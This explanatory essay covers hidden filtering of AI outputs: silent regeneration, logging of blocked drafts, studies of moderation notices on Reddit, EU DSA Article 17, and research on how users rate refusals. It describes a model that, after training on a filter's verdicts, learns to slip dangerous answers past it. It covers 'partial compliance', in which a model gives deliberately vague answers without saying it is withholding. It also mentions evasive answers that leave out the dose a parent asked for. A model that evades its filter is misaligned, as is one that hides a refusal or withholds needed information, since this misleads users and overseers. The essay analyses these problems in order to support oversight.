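Google's image service Imagen can return fewer pictures than the developer asked for. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives an example in which a developer requests four images and gets two, with no mention of the others. According to that page, the developer has to turn on a setting called "includeRaiReason" to get a reason. But Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists the setting as on by default, so it is safest to set it explicitly. Google also tells users of its video service Veo that if they get fewer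 videos than they requested, a filter blocked some of the output.

The missing images are useful evidence even without a stated reason. Receiving two of four requested images suggests that the filter passes very roughly half of what the model draws for that prompt. If Google kept generating images until four passed, the developer would always receive four, and only the wait would distinguish a prompt with a 10% pass rate from one with a 100% pass rate.

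The GOV.UK Chat team published a different kind of record, an account of its design choices. *Output guardrails* describes how the team chose to have GPT-4o check each finished answer against several rules in a single prompt. The team noted that a separate check for each rule would be more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. It also accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through during a closed pilot. Outsiders can learn from this how the team designed the filter in July 2024 and what trade-offs it made, but they would need figures from the running service to find out how often the filter was wrong.

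### A minimum log for a system that regenerates

A developer who regenerates silently has to record the blocks, because no user will report them. Four entries are enough to catch the main problems. The table gives their values for the 100,000 requests in the earlier calculation, 1% of which were dangerous, with a cap of one retry.

| Entry | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per request | 96,243 requests passed on the first draft, 2,938 passed on the second, and 819 ended in a refusal | How many users got an answer after a hidden block, and how often the system reached its cap |
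| Block reasons | 4,576 blocks, sorted by the rule that caused them, with drafts that nobody checked listed separately | Which rule causes the retries, and whether the filter was working |
| Pass rate by prompt type, first drafts only | 97% for ordinary prompts, 14% for dangerous ones | A change in the model or the filter that the overall rate would hide |
| Human-checked sample of answers that passed only after a block | 300 answers read, about 4 of them harmful | Harm that the filter missed |

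For the parent's paracetamol question, the log might show a first draft blocked under the self-harm rule and a second draft that passed. If most questions about children's medicines follow the same pattern, the self-harm rule is probably too broad. The reasons alone can't prove this. About 44% of the blocks in the example are false alarms, and somebody has to read a few of the blocked drafts to find out which.

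The developer needs to record the pass rate separately for each type of prompt because dangerous prompts are rare. If training on the filter's verdicts taught the model to write every overdose in teaspoons, the pass rate on dangerous prompts would jump from 14% to about 99%, but the overall rate would rise only from 96.2% to 97.1%, which would look like a slight improvement. Nobody can label prompts as dangerous in advance, so the developer would sort them by subject, such as medicines or household chemicals. The sorting shouldn't depend on the filter under test, or the filter's blind spots could affect the categories too.

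This figure has to exclude retries because the hardest prompts produce the most drafts, as with Redwood's story generator. If a developer counted every draft, raising the retry cap could lower the pass rate even with the same model and filter.

The first three entries depend on the filter's own verdicts, so they can't be used to count the harmful answers it missed. People have to read answers to find those, and answers that passed only after a block are a good place to start. In the example, 1.4% of them are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the answers that passed first time. Finding four harmful answers means reading about 300 from the first group or about 4,000 from the second. Four out of 300 is still a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate from 0.4% to 3.4%, so a small developer would need to combine several months of samples before drawing conclusions about a change.

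This sample can't measure the total harm, though, because 95 of the 135 harmful answers that reach users in the example passed on the first draft. After the training that teaches the model to use teaspoons, nearly all the harmful answers that reach users would pass on the first draft. A sudden rise in the pass rate for one subject is therefore a reason to read first-draft answers on that subject too, particularly if the developer has just changed the model.

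Reviewers should record whether each answer is harmful and, separately, whether it answers the question. If they record only harm, a safe answer that leaves out the dose a worried parent asked about counts as a success, and a developer could keep giving evasive answers like this for months while still scoring very well on safety.

Some of this record-keeping already exists for prompts. Anthropic lets companies on its Enterprise plan run their own security server, which allows or denies each prompt before the model sees it, and Anthropic records every denial in an activity feed. A system that regenerates would have to record its rejected drafts in the same way. The developer could publish totals for the first three entries without releasing anyone's conversations, which would let outsiders see how often the system retries and on what subjects. They would still have to trust the developer's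 account of the fourth, unless an independent reviewer could read the sample.

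## What people learn from being told: Reddit, EU law and chatbot refusals

Developers can learn about a block from a log, but users learn of it only from a notice. Most of the evidence on the effects of such notices comes from Reddit, a site of more than a million discussion communities run by volunteer moderators. When moderators remove a post, Reddit doesn't automatically tell the author, who can still see the post on their own profile page. Some moderators send an explanation, but most communities don't, so researchers can compare removals with and without one.

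A notice can affect how satisfied people are, whether they understand what happened, and what they do next. Studies rarely measure all three, and a gain in one can come with a loss in another.

### Authors who didn't know

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that collected 10,000 recent posts from randomly chosen Reddit communities. It waited three hours for moderators to act, then sent a survey to people whose posts had been removed. After a week they had 907 usable responses.

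Of these authors, 41.8% hadn't noticed the removal until the survey arrived. Much like someone who receives a regenerated answer, they saw nothing unusual. An author who gets no replies to a hidden post can easily conclude that nobody was interested.

About 40% of the people whose posts were removed said they had received an explanation. They were more likely to think the removal was fair (β = 0.384) and slightly more likely to say they would post again (β = 0.088), where β measures the strength of the association in standard deviations. Given the spread of the answers, the differences are roughly one point on a five-point scale for fairness and a quarter of a point for posting again.

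Explanations helped most when they told people something new. Nearly two thirds of the people who got an explanation said it did, and those who said so were more likely to accept the removal as fair. Whether the explanation seemed to come from a person or a bot made no detectable difference.

The survey can't show that the explanations caused these attitudes. Moderators may explain clear-cut removals more often, and people who accept a decision may be more likely to remember the reason for it. Only 8.2% of the people contacted responded, and most respondents were men under 25.

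Satisfaction and understanding need separate measures, as one result shows. People who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to think the removal was fair (β = −0.314). Some complained that they had followed the rules and had their post removed anyway. If they were right, they understood the situation better than people who assumed they must have broken a rule, and were less satisfied because of it.

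### What people did next

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts, so it measured behaviour rather than the intentions reported in the survey. When moderators explained a removal, the user was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

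Some explanations are too vague to teach anything. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the study among people who run online forums, one participant said their software messaged authors with the number of people who had flagged a post. A developer replied that the message also gave a category, such as "spam" or "inappropriate". Someone else answered that an author who thinks the post is fine learns little from "inappropriate". Anthropic's "bio" label has the same weakness, because the parent asking about paracetamol would learn from it which filter fired, but not whether to reword the question or ring someone.

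Silence can have commercial advantages. According to *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog post about the 2019 study, explanations sometimes discouraged people from posting again, while silent removal kept them active as long as they didn't notice it. A site that measures success by the number of posts would have a reason to say nothing, as would a chatbot company that measures success by how often people come back.

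A more recent study of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts, reported by UF Warrington College of Business in 2026, also found that explanations help. After having a post removed, users broke fewer rules and wrote better posts, judged partly by other users' votes. Both effects were stronger when the user got an explanation.

The votes matter because removals can fall without posts improving. An author who learns that a bot deletes posts containing a certain word can drop the word and keep the insult. The bot then removes fewer posts, just as a filter blocks fewer drafts after a model has trained on its outputs. Other users' votes don't depend on the bot, so they are some evidence that the posts improved, although people also vote for jokes and opinions they share.

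Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, ran into the same ambiguity on a much larger scale. They collected 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, each with a public explanation addressed to a particular user, and followed what those users did afterwards. They estimated the probability that each user was self-censoring, meaning posting far less than before, and the probability that the user was resisting, meaning that moderators kept having to step in. Compliance was whatever remained:

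compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

The self-censorship score reaches 50% when someone's posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. A person who keeps posting at the same rate and has no more posts removed scores over 90% for compliance. That person may have learned the rule, found a way around it, or broken it once by accident and never come close to doing so again.

By this measure, notices from bots led to more compliance and less self-censorship than notices from individual moderators or from a community's shared moderator account. Shared accounts led to the most self-censorship. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, whose refusals are all automatic. But bots may handle the more routine cases, and Zhou and colleagues identified bots by the presence of "bot" or "auto" in the username, which will have misclassified some accounts.

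The wording that worked best depended on the violation. Longer explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious. The study tested 480 such combinations, and 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Every removal in the data came with an explanation, so the study can't compare giving a notice with staying silent.

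Explanations on Reddit are often public, so they can also influence people who see them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They matched people who had commented under any of 636 explained removals in June 2022 with similar people who hadn't. Over the next six months the bystanders posted more than their matches, but their posts weren't significantly better.

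The researchers had no record of who read the explanations, so they used commenting in the same thread as a stand-in. People who comment on a lively thread may have been about to become more active anyway, and matching on past behaviour can't rule that out. Their paper also cites a 2021 study by Tyler and colleagues in which people who were taught something about a platform's rules in the week after a removal were less likely to break them again. Other users don't see a chatbot's refusal unless someone posts a screenshot.

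### The cost of explaining

Reddit's moderators are unpaid, and writing explanations takes time. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteers to do the extra work. The finding that bots explain about as well as people largely resolves this concern, because a moderator can write one message for each rule and have software send it.

A chatbot company already has that software, so an extra line of text costs it almost nothing. It worries more about what the line reveals. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues had the same concern about Reddit. Some of their respondents called themselves trolls and had posted things they expected moderators to remove, hoping to get a reaction first. Jhaver and colleagues suggested future research on whether moderators should notify sincere users and bad actors differently.

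That would be difficult for a chatbot, which often has no information beyond the prompt. A system that explains its refusals only to people it trusts also has to decide whether to trust the parent, whose question the filter has just flagged.

Warning people before they post can also help. The survey paper recommended alerting people while they could still fix a formatting mistake, and *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit feature that shows messages while someone is still writing. A health chatbot could similarly state beside the text box that it doesn't give toxic doses and list the number of a poison line. The parent would then know where to turn before the filter checked anything, and an attacker would learn only the general policy.

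### Guessing at hidden demotion

Platforms can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which is called demotion. Hiding someone's posts from others without that person's knowledge is called shadow banning. Both are harder to notice than a removal, because the post is still there and any post can fail to attract attention.

Suppose a site secretly demotes 1 post in 100, and half of the demoted posts and a tenth of the others get almost no response. A post that gets almost no response then has about a 5% chance of having been demoted. An author who blames demotion for every such post will be wrong about 19 times out of 20, but will never see anything that shows the mistake.

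People fill such gaps with informal explanations of how the system works, which researchers call folk theories. In the Reddit survey, many people whose political posts had been removed without notice decided that the moderators were biased against them. One wrote that they "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". The survey couldn't show whether the moderators were in fact biased. Another had no complaint about the removal itself but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed".

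These theories can affect behaviour even when they are wrong. The survey paper describes earlier research on Airbnb hosts, who didn't know how the site ranked their listings in search results. Their theories about the ranking made some of them anxious and led them to waste effort trying to rank higher. ChatGPT users who suspected OpenAI of rerouting messages to save money formed the same kind of theory.

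The survey paper cites a study by DeVito and colleagues, which found that people held most of their folk theories about social media feeds loosely. That suggests accurate information could correct them. But the paper also cites research by Kizilcec in which too much information about a system reduced people's trust in it. Lower trust may be more accurate if the information shows that the system makes a lot of mistakes.

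### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which are companies that store information for their users. If such a company restricts something a user has supplied because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms, it must send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This rule has applied to services of every size since February 2024.

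The duty to give reasons applies when a company removes content, disables access to it or demotes it. The Act's preamble mentions shadow banning as well. Companies must also give reasons when they cut off a user's payments, suspend the service or close the account.

The statement has to describe the restriction and the facts behind it, name the law or contract term the company relied on, and explain how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated tools to find the content or decide what to do with it. The user must receive it by the time the restriction takes effect.

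A company doesn't have to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, which in practice mostly means spam. The Act has separate rules for removals ordered by a court or public authority.

Article 17 has no general exception for notices that might help someone evade a filter. Anthropic argued for hiding its safeguard in Fable 5 on the grounds that people can probe what they can see. Under Article 17, that argument would not excuse a social network that secretly demoted posts. The spam exception does cover spammers, who have an obvious interest in probing filters.

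Online platforms other than small companies must also send their statements, with personal data removed, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. It holds billions of entries. Anyone can use it to see, for example, how often a platform reported demoting videos, on what grounds, and whether software made the decisions.

The database, like a log of a filter's blocks, leaves out harmful material the platform failed to catch. Its entries don't include the content itself, so a reader can't judge whether a decision was right. It also depends on platforms reporting honestly, so a demotion that a platform hides from the user will probably be missing from the database too.

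**Article 17 doesn't cover a chatbot's own output.** It applies to information that users supply, whereas the company's model wrote the blocked draft, and the company isn't storing it at a user's request. The company can therefore discard five drafts and deliver the sixth, refuse to answer, or use a different model's answer without having to give anyone a statement of reasons under this article.

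The article still applies when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a social media post and the platform removes it. The platform owes that person a statement because the person supplied the text. The article could also apply to a chatbot company that hosts material for its users, such as customised chatbots they have published for others. It is less clear whether closing an ordinary chatbot account requires a statement, because that depends on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

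### Why people like a vague answer

The Reddit results don't fully apply to chatbots. Reddit moderators remove text that the user wrote, and the user can learn to write something else. When a filter blocks a chatbot's draft, the model wrote the text, and the person asking may have done nothing wrong. The parent, for example, has no rule to learn. A good notice would help the parent realise that the answer is incomplete and find the missing part somewhere safer.

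*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. Each of 480 people in the United States judged eight answers. For each one, they read a neutral question and imagined a given motive for asking it. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. They then read an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several seven-point scales.

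The study compared five kinds of answer. Here is how each might look for the paracetamol question, which wasn't part of the study.

| Kind of answer | What the parent might read |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't give toxic doses because the information could be used for self-harm." |
| Redirection | "I can't give a figure, but here is how to store medicines safely." |
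| Partial compliance | "Paracetamol can be dangerous for small children, and the risk depends on several things." |
| Full compliance | The dose, with advice on what to do |

People rated all four kinds of refusal lower than a full answer. They rated direct refusals lowest and partial compliance highest of the four, with explanations and redirections in between. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

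The motive participants had to imagine made almost no difference to their overall ratings. They preferred a full answer even when it was malicious. People playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than people playing a harmless role did to a mistaken one. A developer who tuned a chatbot purely for satisfaction would end up helping malicious users as well as harmless ones.

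Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that it is refusing anything. They write that it creates "an illusion of compliance", but they still recommend it, and on these figures it looks like the ideal compromise. They found that nine language models seldom used it, and that the reward models developers use to score answers in training often ranked it last.

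The study didn't test whether participants realized that the system was withholding information. They rated how far the model had complied, so a low rating would show that they found the answer thin. But the reported results don't show whether they thought this was because the model lacked the information, the question was unclear, or the system was withholding something.

Participants also rated partial compliance as more transparent than direct refusal, even though a direct refusal states that it is a refusal and partial compliance hides it. They may have been reacting to the lack of any reason in "I can't answer that", which is a fair complaint. Either way, a high transparency score doesn't show that people knew what the system had done.

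Participants also had no real use for the answers. They were playing a role and read only one reply to each question, so a missing detail never mattered to them. A parent with a sick child might be satisfied with a vague answer at first but furious an hour later, when they need the missing detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations have several turns and that they couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles.

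Silent regeneration can produce partial compliance even if no one chose it, because the drafts that pass the safety check may be the ones that leave out a detail the user asked for, such as a dose. If a company asked users to rate the answers they got under regeneration and under visible refusal, regeneration would probably score higher. Those ratings could measure satisfaction accurately without showing that users had stopped getting what they asked for.

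### Testing whether people notice

Redirection is the closest response in the study to an honest version of partial compliance, since the system says it is declining and then offers something related. People liked it less than partial compliance. This may be because the refusal was stated openly, but the two kinds of answer also differ in content, so the study can't show which difference was responsible.

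A simple experiment could test what people learn from being told that a chatbot has left something out. Researchers would show all participants the same vague answer, but half would also see a sentence such as "I've left out the dose; a poison line can tell you." They would then ask participants how satisfied they were and whether they thought the chatbot had withheld something, didn't know, or had told them all there was to know.

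This wouldn't need many people. If 50% of those who saw the plain version realised something was missing, and 70% of those who saw the extra sentence did, about 95 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zheng and colleagues recruited more than twice that many in total.

Later behaviour is harder to measure but matters more. The researchers could give participants a task that depends on the missing detail, such as deciding whether an imaginary child needs urgent help, and let them search elsewhere first. If 80% of the people who see the extra sentence look for the dose and 40% of the others do, the notice has doubled the share who look, even if it lowered the average satisfaction score.

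Some participants should play attackers, with a reward for getting the blocked information out of the chatbot. Comparing how many attempts they need with and without the extra sentence would test the main safety argument for silence, which is that a visible block helps attackers.
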